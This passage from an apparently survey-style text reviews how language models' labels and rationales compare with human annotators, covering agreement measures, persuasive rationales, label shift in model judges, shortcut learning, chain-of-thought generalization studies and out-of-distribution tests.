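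With so few annotators per comment, the human distributions are rough estimates, so even a perfect model would show some divergence. The language models were also fairly small. Still, the weak correlation suggests that repeated answers from one model are a poor guide to where people will disagree. The political science study instead compared many different models, and disagreement among them was a more useful signal.

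### Overlap between reasons

Two people can also agree on a label for different reasons. If each can choose several reasons from a list, Jaccard overlap measures how similar their choices are. It divides the number of reasons they share by the number that at least one of them chose:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a person labels an act wrong because it causes harm and breaks a promise, and a model outputs the same label with the reasons that the act causes harm and shows disrespect. The labels match, but the two rationales share one of three distinct reasons, so their overlap is 1/3.

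In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared labels and reasons on 500 short moral cases from the ETHICS benchmark, with 100 from each of five areas: commonsense morality, duties and excuses (deontology), justice, overall welfare and character. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each case, and seven models received the same instructions. In the commonsense cases, annotators and models that judged an act wrong also chose one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect.

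The study's three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the annotators' majority label in 88.3% to 88.9% of cases, and the best open model did so in 85.9%. Two annotators agreed with each other in 88.1% of cases on average. A majority label is easier to match than one person's label, so these similar figures don't show that the frontier models agree with people as well as people agree with each other. The pairwise figure implies that the three annotators split on about 18% of cases and that an average annotator matched the majority about 94% of the time. Part of the annotators' advantage over the models comes from their own votes counting toward the majority.

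The paper's kappa values are also hard to compare, at 0.849 to 0.857 for frontier models against the majority and 0.755 among people. Each area has only two possible labels, so chance agreement should be about one half, and raw agreement of 0.889 should give a kappa of about 0.78. The models' higher values would make sense if the researchers pooled the labels of all five areas for the models but not for the annotators, since pooling lowers the estimate of chance agreement.

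Agreement on reasons was lower. The first two rows below show Jaccard overlap, and the last two show raw agreement because annotators chose only one reason for those.

| Reasons compared | Between people | Between frontier models | Between open models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense cases | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
| Principles, deontology cases | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
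| Status of the excuse, deontology cases | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Reason given, justice cases | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

On the commonsense cases, people's reasons overlapped with models' reasons (0.35) only slightly less than with other people's (0.42). The frontier models' reasons overlapped much more with one another (0.69), so they varied less than people's did. The last column combines frontier and open models, so it does not show how close the frontier models alone came to people.

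The reasons that annotators and models chose are clearer evidence of a difference between them. In one deontology case, the question "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" gets the reply "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and every model rejected this excuse, but two of the annotators classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classed it as morally wrong. Across the deontology cases, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while frontier models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). In the commonsense cases, both groups cited harm most often, but frontier models cited respect more often than people did, and promises and honesty less often.

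These differences are too regular to be random variation among annotators. However, the annotators shared a Central European background, and the researchers selected the cases and used only one set of instructions. The chosen reasons also do not show what caused a model's answer, as Machidon and colleagues point out.

### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

A model can overlap with people more than they overlap with one another, so the overlap of 0.42 between people is not the most a model could reach. Suppose three people choose the principles {harm, respect}, {harm, promises} and {harm}. Their average overlap with one another is (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2) / 3, or 0.44. A model that chooses only harm has an average overlap with them of (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) / 3, or 0.67, because it includes the principle they share and leaves out those chosen by only one person.

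*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to make the same point about labels. A real example appears in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), where three experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of annotations and with a language model on 95.7%. This does not show that the model is better than the experts, because favouring the most common answer also raises agreement. *ACORN* (2024) proposes replacing one randomly chosen human rater with a model and measuring agreement again. If agreement falls, the model departs from the range of human answers, and if it rises, the model leans towards the majority.

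Texts that people disagree about are usually harder for models too. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), two people coded descriptions of rituals for six features. Models did better on features with higher human kappa (correlation 0.61). Their average F1 was 0.57 for singing, where human kappa was 0.92, and 0.31 for two features where kappa was below 0.40. The paper describes human disagreement as an approximate ceiling on model performance. However, six features are few, and human disagreement can't explain the models' mediocre result on singing, because the coders hardly disagreed about it.

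The limit on agreement depends on what the model has to match. On the swing pair, no single answer can match a randomly chosen person more than 75% of the time. But a model can match the majority label every time, and one that reports probabilities could in principle reproduce the split exactly.

### How a rationale changes people's answers

All these measures assume that people judged the items independently of the model. If they read the model's rationale first, their answers may change. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe et al., 2025) tested this with 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, half from SocialIQA and half from CommonsenseQA. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against the correct answer, and did the same for one incorrect answer. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument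 for "bedroom", the correct answer, was that a bedroom is private and quiet, and the argument against was that many people share one.

Raters judged how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). They saw the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each answer in each condition, which gave 3,000 new ratings. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. The table shows the averages.

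| Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA, correct | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| SIQA, incorrect | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| CQA, correct | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| CQA, incorrect | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments against an answer lowered readers' plausibility ratings, most of all for correct answers. Arguments in favour raised their ratings of incorrect answers but lowered their ratings of correct ones. The researchers suggest that readers may start to doubt something obvious when someone argues for it. Language models that rated the same answers gave correct answers higher ratings when shown arguments in favour.

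Because different people gave the earlier ratings, part of the change from "no argument" could reflect differences between the groups. Comparing arguments for and against avoids this problem, and the average rating still differed by 0.6 to 1.1 points. The study used one model's arguments and raters in the United States. Few of its questions had definite answers, so the effect may be smaller where people can check the facts.

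When collecting labels, it is safest to ask for the label first and show the rationale afterwards. Otherwise, a persuasive rationale can raise label agreement by moving people towards the model's answer, even if it is wrong. If raters may revise their answer after reading the rationale, keeping both answers lets researchers measure the rationale's influence. Showing arguments on both sides is not a substitute for asking first, because in Palta and colleagues' data it still lowered the ratings of correct answers by about 0.7 points.

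### When the mix of labels changes

Agreement can also change when the model and people's standards stay the same. Suppose a language model judges whether answers are acceptable, and we treat human labels as correct. The model accepts 90% of the answers people accept (its sensitivity) and rejects 80% of the answers people reject (its specificity). Under label shift, both rates stay the same while the share of acceptable answers changes.

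| | Half of answers acceptable | A tenth acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 55% | 27% |
| Raw agreement with people | 85% | 81% |
| Judge's acceptances that are right | 82% | 33% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.40 |

In the second column, 100 of every 1,000 answers are acceptable, and the judge accepts 90 of them. It also wrongly accepts 180 of the other 900, so only 90 of its 270 acceptances are right. The judge is no worse at recognizing either kind of answer, and raw agreement barely changes, but kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.40.

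The judge's acceptance rate of 27% also overestimates the true share of acceptable answers, which is 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to correct such estimates using a calibration sample, a set of answers labelled by both people and the judge. In this example, suppose half of the answers in that sample are acceptable, but only 10% of the new answers are.

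| Method | Estimated share (true share: 10%) | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Use the judge's acceptance rate | 27% | Nothing, but the judge's two kinds of error must cancel out |
| Use the share from the calibration sample | 50% | The share of acceptable answers |
| Add the average difference between human and judge labels | 22% | That average difference |
| Weight each verdict by how often it was right in the sample | 30% | How often each verdict is right |
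| Rogan–Gladen correction | 10% | Sensitivity and specificity |

The third method is the basis of prediction-powered inference, a popular way of combining a few human labels with many machine ones. It and the fourth method work well when the calibration sample resembles the new data, but here the fourth gives a worse estimate than no correction. Only the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used for screening tests since 1978, survives the shift:

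θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here p is the judge's acceptance rate. In the example, θ is (0.27 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10. The correction estimates the overall share but does not change individual verdicts, so two thirds of the judge's acceptances are still wrong.

Correcting for a judge's errors also requires enough human labels to estimate its sensitivity and specificity well. Those labels might be more useful for directly estimating the share of positive cases in the new data. Under Lee and colleagues' large-sample formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity can give a more precise estimate than direct human labelling only if both exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier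 benchmark.

The correction fails if sensitivity or specificity changes, for example because the new answers are longer and the judge treats long answers differently. Estimating both values separately for short and long answers can help. It is harder to correct for a change in how many texts people disagree about. In the political science studies, models matched a person's label much less often on such texts, so a judge calibrated on clear cases will probably have lower sensitivity and specificity on ambiguous ones. Lee and colleagues' method assumes that people agree or have settled their differences by a fixed rule. Detecting a change in how many texts people disagree about requires several people to label some of the new texts.

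## How gaps in training data distort explanations

A shortcut does the most harm when the training data contain few cases where it fails. A model can then score well by following the shortcut, even if each input also contains a more reliable cue, and its rationales may not mention the shortcut.

### A shortcut that beats a better cue

Suppose two labels are equally common and each input contains two cues, a real one and a shortcut. The real cue points to the right label 80% of the time, both in training and in use. The shortcut does so 90% of the time in training but only 50% of the time in use. Among inputs with the same label, the two cues are independent.

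In training, the cues disagree on 26% of inputs. The shortcut alone is right on 18% of all inputs (0.9 × 0.2) and the real cue alone on 8% (0.1 × 0.8), so when they disagree, the shortcut's label is right 69% of the time (18/26). When they agree, their shared label is right 97% of the time. The best predictor on the training data therefore always gives the shortcut's label, and the real cue affects only how confident the predictor is.

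| | Share of training inputs | Accuracy in training | Share of inputs in use | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree | 74% | 97% | 50% | 80% |
| Cues disagree | 26% | 69% | 50% | 20% |
| All inputs | 100% | 90% | 100% | 50% |

The predictor's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, but its confidence hardly falls. It still assigns probabilities of 97% and 69%, which average 83% in use. A predictor that used only the real cue would have stayed at 80% accuracy.

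More training data of the same kind would not help, because this predictor is already the best possible for those data. The data contain too few examples in which the shortcut fails. If more than a quarter of the training examples came from the conditions of use, the shortcut's overall reliability would drop below 80%, and the best predictor would use the real cue.

### Why the rationale can leave the shortcut out

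Suppose the shortcut is the word "sleeping", which often occurs in SNLI contradictions. The premise is "A girl lies curled up under a blanket on the back seat of a car", and the hypothesis is "The girl is sleeping." Most people would probably answer "neutral". A model answers "contradiction" because of that word, and then writes, "The girl is riding in a car, so she is not asleep in bed."

This rationale fits the predicted label and cites a real detail of the premise, but it omits how often "sleeping" accompanied "contradiction" in training. The model learned to imitate human rationales that describe scenes and actions, so it is unlikely to write a sentence about word frequencies. Ross and colleagues, whose training experiments are discussed later, had all their self-rationalizing models write the rationale after the label, so a model could choose a label because of a word association and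 then write a rationale that leaves the association out.

The omission is harder to notice when the cues agree, because the rationale can cite the real cue, which does support the label. In the two-cue example, the label is right 80% of the time on such inputs. But the model would have given the same label without the real cue. To discover this, someone would have to change one cue at a time and see that the model's label flips when the shortcut is reversed but not when the real cue is. Turpin and colleagues' experiments with hidden cues, described earlier, worked similarly, but their cues were in the prompt, not in the training data.

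### Testing features for a link to the label

Finding shortcuts requires a definition of which correlations are spurious. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a strict definition, under which any correlation between the label and a single simple feature, such as one word, is spurious in a language-understanding task. A film review that contains "amazing" is more likely to be positive, but a competent reader wouldn't decide on that basis alone, because the word can also appear in sarcastic or negated sentences.

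Their test compares how often a label accompanies a word with how often it would do so by chance:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is 1/3 for SNLI's three labels. A word that occurs 900 times and has one label 40% of the time gets a z of 4.2. A word that occurs 90,000 times gets the same z if it has one label only 34% of the time. The test can therefore detect slight imbalances in common words, which a ranking by p̂ alone would miss.

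Ross and colleagues applied the test to SNLI's training data. These ten features had the highest scores:

| Feature | z | Linked label |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% word overlap | 140.16 | Entailment |
| "for" | 93.86 | Neutral |
| "to" | 83.30 | Neutral |
| "sleeping" | 80.68 | Contradiction |
| "there" | 78.11 | Entailment |
| "outside" | 77.64 | Entailment |
| "nobody" | 68.44 | Contradiction |
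| "outdoors" | 65.17 | Entailment |
| "no" | 52.58 | Contradiction |
| "cat" | 50.72 | Contradiction |

Many of these probably reflect how crowdworkers wrote hypotheses to fit assigned labels. They could easily make a hypothesis neutral by adding a purpose ("to buy food", "for his wife"), or contradict a caption by replacing an activity with sleep. Gardner and colleagues model such habits as selective rejection. Suppose a feature is equally common with two labels, but writers discard a fraction r of the examples that pair it with one of them. Among the remaining examples with that feature, the other label's share rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r), or two thirds if r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change that share and only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

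A high z is thus evidence that a correlation exists, but it doesn't measure how strong the correlation is. In the commonsense question-answering dataset that Ross and colleagues also tested, the highest score was 3.50, for "fountain". SNLI has about 72 times as many training examples, which by itself would make scores about 8.5 times as high for equally frequent and equally unbalanced words. Ross and colleagues also used a low threshold, a z of 2, which a harmless feature exceeds about 2% of the time for any given label. Some of the 3,496 features they found in SNLI are therefore probably chance results, though not the ten above.

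A correlation in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. Gardner and colleagues tested this by giving trained models single-word inputs. For a model trained on SNLI, the probability of the label linked to the word was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest scores than for the 50 with the lowest. On RTE, a far smaller dataset, the difference was 2 points. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

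The test also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a real cue. In the two-cue example, both cues would get high scores, and only data from the conditions of use would show which one keeps working. Gardner and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every single-feature correlation is spurious. This assumption suits inference, where the answer depends on how two texts relate, but it suits some other tasks less well. They accept that using "amazing" is sensible if the goal is simply to classify reviews.

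### Confidence in shortcut-driven errors

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested whether shortcut errors can be caught by looking for answers the model is unsure of. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise the researchers drew it at random. They trained small language models on half of these people and kept others for testing.

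When ρ was 0, some methods for detecting made-up answers worked well, including measures of the model's uncertainty and classifiers trained on its internal activity. At a ρ of 0.9, most performed poorly, because a familiar surname led to a confident answer even about a stranger. The researchers also trained models to reply "I don't know" about people they had not seen. Stronger correlations made these models refuse less often and made them less accurate about people they had seen. Models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

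Wang and colleagues tested existing models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, on short factual questions. They could not control the correlations in these models' training data, so they measured how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The more often the names appeared together, the higher the models rated their confidence and the more often ten repeated answers agreed. Among answers whose names appeared together most often, most detectors did little better than chance on the two open models tested. This measure is only a rough stand-in for a spurious correlation, because true facts also bring names together, so the experiment with invented people is better evidence about the cause.

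Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this result for kernel regression, a simpler method that approximates very wide neural networks. In their model, one region of inputs has labels that are 99% predictable from position, and another has labels set by coin tosses. A predictor that fits every training example and still generalizes becomes confident about new inputs throughout the predictable region, so no fixed confidence threshold can separate training inputs from new ones there. But these confident predictions are right 99% of the time on data like the training data, and the confidence is misplaced only when the correlation changes, as in the two-cue example.

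### DataAlchemy: chains of reasoning on letter strings

With ordinary language models, nobody can say exactly which cases the training data left out. To remove this uncertainty, Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained models from scratch to transform short strings of letters in an artificial setting called DataAlchemy (*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, 2025, revised 2026). One operation rotates each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA.

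A typical problem asks for two operations in order. The model writes its intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. To rotate APPL and then shift it, the model should write NCCY, note that the shift remains, and answer CCYN. A program can check both the steps and the answer.

The researchers changed the task, the length or the format between training and testing. In one test of a changed task, models had to rotate a string twice. Models trained on this task got every chain exactly right. Models trained on the other three pairs (rotate then shift, shift then rotate, shift twice) got 0.01% right, although their training data included rotation in both positions. Models trained on only one other pair got none right. New letters caused similar failures. A model trained on strings from the first half of the alphabet answered questions about the second half with intermediate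 strings from the first.

#### Right steps with wrong answers, and the reverse

In one example, a model trained only on "rotate, then shift" had to rotate HUSP twice. It correctly gave UHFC as the first result, but then named the shift as the remaining operation and answered HFCU. A second rotation would have restored HUSP. In a later experiment that added an operation for reversing a string, one model got 100% of the intermediate steps right on a new pair of operations but only 9% of the final answers.

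Models also reached correct answers through steps that didn't follow the instructions. Rotating letters and shifting their positions gives the same result in either order. Asked to shift APPL and then rotate it, a model that has practised the other order can write NCCY instead of PPLA as its intermediate step and still reach the correct answer, CCYN. When the researchers used shifting and reversing, where order matters, both steps and answers had zero accuracy on the swapped order.

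Zhao and colleagues call a model's reasoning steps unfaithful when a correct answer follows wrong steps. But the model may actually have rotated first, in which case the steps faithfully describe the wrong procedure. In either case, checking only the answers or only the steps would give a false picture of the other.

#### Changes of length and format

Models trained on four-letter strings scored 100% on four-letter strings and 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters. They also tended to write as many steps as their training examples had. Asked to rotate AABD once, a model trained on double rotations wrote a longer chain and returned AABD unchanged, which is the result of rotating it twice.

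To vary the format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question, and accuracy fell steadily as they changed more of them. Adding a meaningless symbol leaves the intended problem fairly clear to a person, but deleting a letter or an operation creates a different problem.

The revised paper repeats the tests with two existing models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, after training them further on the letter problems. Exact matches on new pairs of operations fell from 100% to 8.5% and 0.01%. When trained only on two-step problems, both models scored 0% on one-step problems and at most 0.3% on three-step problems. This training was intensive, with 24,000 updates of 128 sequences each, or about 3 million in total. It may have taught the models that every problem has two steps, in which case the results reflect the effects of narrow training rather than the models' earlier abilities.

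Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers added examples of the new task, even though these made up well under 0.1% of the data. They describe this as a patch that slightly widens what counts as familiar. We would also expect the rise if the models had already learned the operations and lacked only evidence that they could occur in the new combination. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

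### What the DataAlchemy bound proves

Zhao and colleagues support their account with a bound on the test risk, the model's average loss on the test distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / (2n))

- **R_test** is the test risk.
- **R̂_train** is the average loss on the training examples.
- **B** is the largest possible loss on one example, and the smallest is 0.
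- **Δ** is the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The proof uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.
- **n** is the number of training examples.
- **δ** is the allowed probability that the bound fails because of an unlucky sample.

An upper bound limits how badly a model can do, but does not show that it must do badly. A model can fail when Δ is large, but one that has learned the operations correctly would have zero loss on both distributions, however far apart they are.

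The bound is also uninformative once Δ reaches 0.5, because the middle term then equals B, the maximum possible loss. For losses between 0 and B, the factor of 2 is unnecessary, and without it the bound would be informative for any Δ below 1. But when the test contains only a pair of operations that never occurs in training, the distributions don't overlap and Δ is 1, so the bound would still not predict the fall to 0.01% in the main experiment. The paper also proposes separate scores for novelty in task, length and format as values of Δ, but does not show that they are at least as large as the total variation distance, which the proof would require.

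The sampling term has a more basic problem. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to independent losses of a model chosen without looking at the sample, but training chooses the model to have a low loss on that sample. As written, the proof therefore does not cover a trained model. Suppose a model memorizes 10,000 training examples and gets everything else wrong. Its training loss is 0. With Δ at 0, B at 1 and δ at 0.05, the formula would give a test risk of at most 0.012, but on inputs that rarely repeat, the true risk is close to 1. The proof would work with a separate sample that played no part in training, or with an extra term for how flexible the model is.

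According to another theorem in the paper, success falls exponentially once novelty passes a threshold. The exponential decline follows directly from the proof's assumption that each new letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1. The threshold in the proof is ln(π₀)/κ, where π₀ is the success rate on familiar problems and κ is a positive constant. Since π₀ is at most 1, the threshold is never above zero, so it does not mark a point at which reasoning starts to fail.

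### When chains of reasoning carry over

Other theoretical work examines how step-by-step reasoning can help with unfamiliar problems. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses multiplication as an example. A model that has practised only single-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition can work out the unfamiliar product 7 × 26 in four familiar steps: 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182.

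They show that the expected error is at most the sum of two parts. The oracle-trajectory risk is the error on the last question if every earlier answer was correct, and it is small if the chain leads to questions like those in training. The trajectory-mismatch risk comes from reaching a different last question. For example, if the model answers 15 to 7 × 2, it goes on to 150 and then correctly computes 150 + 42 = 192, but it should have been adding 140 + 42.

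How fast such errors grow depends on how much each step enlarges a difference inherited from the steps before it. Let a be the product of two factors: how much the model's answers can magnify a difference between questions, and how much the rule for forming the next question can magnify earlier differences. In the main case, the mismatch after K steps is proportional to

1 + a + a² + … + a^(K−2)

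With 11 steps, this sum is about 2 if a is 0.5, 10 if a is 1, and 1,023 if a is 2. So errors can stay bounded, grow linearly or grow exponentially. If the model shrinks differences but the rule enlarges them, errors can grow exponentially even when a is below 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that without limits on how much differences can grow, a model can be almost right on every question and still have an arbitrarily large final error.

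This theory treats the rule for choosing the next question as given. In the HUSP example, the rotation was correct, but the model named the wrong next operation. The theory describes how such a mistake would spread, but not why a gap in the training data causes it. It also assumes a fixed number of steps and no randomness in the model's output.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, provide a bound that does cover a model chosen on its own training sample. For a task with T steps of k tokens each, and n training examples per step, the risk on the whole task is at most

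(Bk / log 2) · [Σ_i R̂_i + 2TC + 3B√(2T log(4/δ) / n)]

R̂_i is the training risk on step i, and C, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the set of models could fit random noise. The bound holds for all models in the set at once, so it holds for whichever one training selects. A set of models that can memorize anything has a large C, so the bound is loose in the memorization example above. If the steps in the new task differ from those in training, the bound gains another term for that difference.

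The bound is very loose as a numerical guarantee. With 30 tokens per step, it is informative only if the terms in the square brackets add up to less than log 2 / 30, or about 0.023. C also grows with the number of parameters, so for a model with billions of parameters and a few thousand examples, the bound far exceeds any possible loss. It still shows why reusing one well-learned step can be enough for a long task, and that errors at each step can add up.

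The accompanying experiments resembled DataAlchemy but had very different results. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on strings of six symbols with five operations, such as reversing the string and removing duplicates. The table shows accuracy on problems with three to nine steps.

| Training problems | Writes out the steps? | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
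| 3 steps | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 steps | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

Models also coped with operations that they had practised only in isolation. On nine-step problems that included such an operation, accuracy ranged from 67% to 87%, depending on the operation. When models did not write down the current string and the remaining operations at every step, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%.

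Accuracy declined with length more than the accumulation of small errors can explain. If the per-step success rate on three-step problems had held for longer ones, nine-step accuracy would be about 98%, not 79%. Individual steps apparently became harder too, perhaps because the model had to read longer lists of remaining operations than any in its training data, which strictly makes the steps themselves out-of-distribution.

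Liang and colleagues started from a pretrained model and used about 1,660 three-step problems with varied combinations of operations. In DataAlchemy, a model trained on at most three pairs before being tested on a new one. The contrast suggests varied combinations in training matter a great deal, but the studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

Experiments with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, have had similar results. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained on worked combinations solved about 40% of string problems with four nested operations, and about 50% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3%, even with twice as much training, because the model rarely produced a correct answer that could be rewarded. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also reports better results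 on new combinations when reinforcement learning follows training on worked examples. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a small model trained on problems of up to four steps generalized to problems of up to eleven.

The results were worse outside such simple tasks. *OMEGA* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on separate mathematical skills, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined them. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) had more success with programs that simulate bouncing objects. The model solved 60% to 70% of problems with unseen combinations of features, but almost none that involved a new kind of motion.

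### Is the reasoning a mirage?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is largely a "brittle mirage" that reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down outside that data. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a blog post about the paper, Goedecke objects that the paper's letter problems require following a fixed procedure, whereas reasoning involves trying an approach, noticing that it fails and changing course. Goedecke also argues that the paper's model, with about 600,000 parameters, is too small to represent modern systems, and that the paper never compares models with people, who also rely on templates and do worse outside their field.

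The objection about size is weaker now that the revised paper includes models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and the two larger pretrained ones. The comparison with people is less damaging than Goedecke suggests, at least for these problems, because someone who understood both operations could easily do one of them twice. But the objection about the task still holds. A model trained on only a handful of fixed procedures has had no chance to learn how to correct itself, so its failures cannot show that models trained on varied problems lack that ability.

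The strongest evidence against the general claim comes from mathematics. In "The Mathocalypse", Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been a central open problem about the limits of efficient approximation. The release included a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified that proof as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis".

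No training data contained these proofs. If they count as "within the training distribution" because they recombine familiar steps, the phrase covers so much that the claim can no longer be used to predict failure on new problems. DataAlchemy is still good evidence for the narrower claim that a model trained on too few combinations can write fluent steps without having learned the general procedure.

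Lean rejects a proof with a faulty step however convincing it looks, so researchers can discard failed attempts and keep one that passes. The proofs therefore do not show that a model's rationales are usually sound. A proof is also valid no matter how the model found it, but a rationale for a label is supposed to explain why the model chose that label, and checking the argument alone cannot establish whether it does.

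Many human labels have no automatic checker either. No program can confirm that "neutral" is the right label for the girl in the car, because the right label is the one people would choose after reading the two sentences. If a model relies on a shortcut and answers "contradiction" with a plausible reason, only a human reader can reject the answer, and the reason may persuade that reader.

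## How labels and explanations fare outside the training distribution

In early tests on unfamiliar text, people graded the explanations by hand. The tests were small, but they showed that labels and explanations can get worse at very different rates.

### Early transfer tests

Camburu and colleagues took the label-first network they had trained on SNLI's image captions and tested it without further training on two other NLI datasets. Like SNLI, SICK-E consists of short, mostly descriptive sentences, while MultiNLI draws on many genres of written and spoken English. Label accuracy fell by similar amounts, from 84% on SNLI to 54% on SICK-E and 57% on MultiNLI. They also graded the explanations for the first 100 pairs in each new dataset. Among pairs the network labeled correctly, 31% of the explanations were correct on SICK-E, close to the 35% on SNLI, but only 2% on MultiNLI.

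Even the wrong explanations for SICK-E were generally valid statements on the right topic, whereas those for MultiNLI were mostly nonsense. One likely reason is that the network could write only with a vocabulary of about 12,000 words, all common in SNLI or its explanations.

Two years later, *NILE* used language models pretrained on much broader text. Three copies of GPT-2 each write an explanation for one of the three labels, and a classifier then scores the explanations and picks a label. The researchers compared several designs. The table's explanation columns give the share of correctly labelled pairs, in a sample of 100, that also had correct explanations.

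| Design | Labels, SNLI | Labels, MultiNLI | Explanations, SNLI | Explanations, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label first (2018 network) | 84% | 57% | 35% | 2% |
| One explanation, then a label from it alone | 86% | 56% | 92% | 47% |
| Three explanations, then a label from them alone | 88% | 61% | 92% | 75% |
| Three explanations, then a label from them and the pair | 91% | 73% | 91% | 71% |
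| Label first, then the matching explanation | 91% | 79% | 90% | 69% |

Different people graded the 2018 network's explanations using a different rule, so its explanation scores are only roughly comparable to those of the newer designs. Among the newer designs, the two that chose a label from explanations alone lost 27 to 30 points of label accuracy on MultiNLI, while the label-first design lost 12. When the label depends entirely on the explanation, a bad explanation usually leads to a wrong label. The label-first design avoided this because its explanations did not affect its labels.

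### A test on 19 datasets

Yang and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2025. They used 19 datasets: nine for NLI (including HANS), six for fact-checking, and four for checking whether a machine-written summary is consistent with the original article. They chose two open models, T5-Large and OLMo-7B, because the pretraining data of both are public. This let them exclude datasets that T5 had been trained on, although its training had still included NLI examples from other datasets.

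The researchers fine-tuned 402 versions of T5 and 302 of OLMo on either e-SNLI or e-FEVER. They trained some on the full dataset and others on small samples, mostly of 4 to 128 examples per label. All learned to write the label first and then the explanation.

The researchers rated explanations on all 19 datasets with the Acceptability score, which comes from an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on people's judgments of explanations for SNLI pairs. Given the two texts, a label and an explanation, the model estimates the probability that people would accept the explanation. The table shows average Acceptability, multiplied by 100, and macro F1, which averages each label's F1 score so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

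| Model and training data | F1: NLI | F1: fact-checking | F1: summaries | Acceptability: NLI | Acceptability: fact-checking | Acceptability: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, all of e-SNLI | 58.4 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 44.4 | 28.9 | 19.6 |
| T5, all of e-FEVER | 55.7 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 18.5 | 17.7 | 22.4 |
| OLMo, 128 per label from e-SNLI | 55.0 | 55.2 | 58.3 | 38.6 | 26.2 | 17.9 |
| OLMo, 128 per label from e-FEVER | 61.0 | 64.2 | 66.8 | 36.6 | 27.6 | 22.1 |

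OLMo trained on e-FEVER predicted labels best overall, and T5 trained on e-SNLI had the highest Acceptability. F1 scores are not comparable across columns because all the summary datasets have two labels and most of the others have three. Random guessing gives a macro F1 of about 50 on a balanced dataset with two labels, so T5's 52.8 on summaries is close to chance. On HANS, where guessing gets half the labels right, the four models' accuracy ranged from 55% to 69%.

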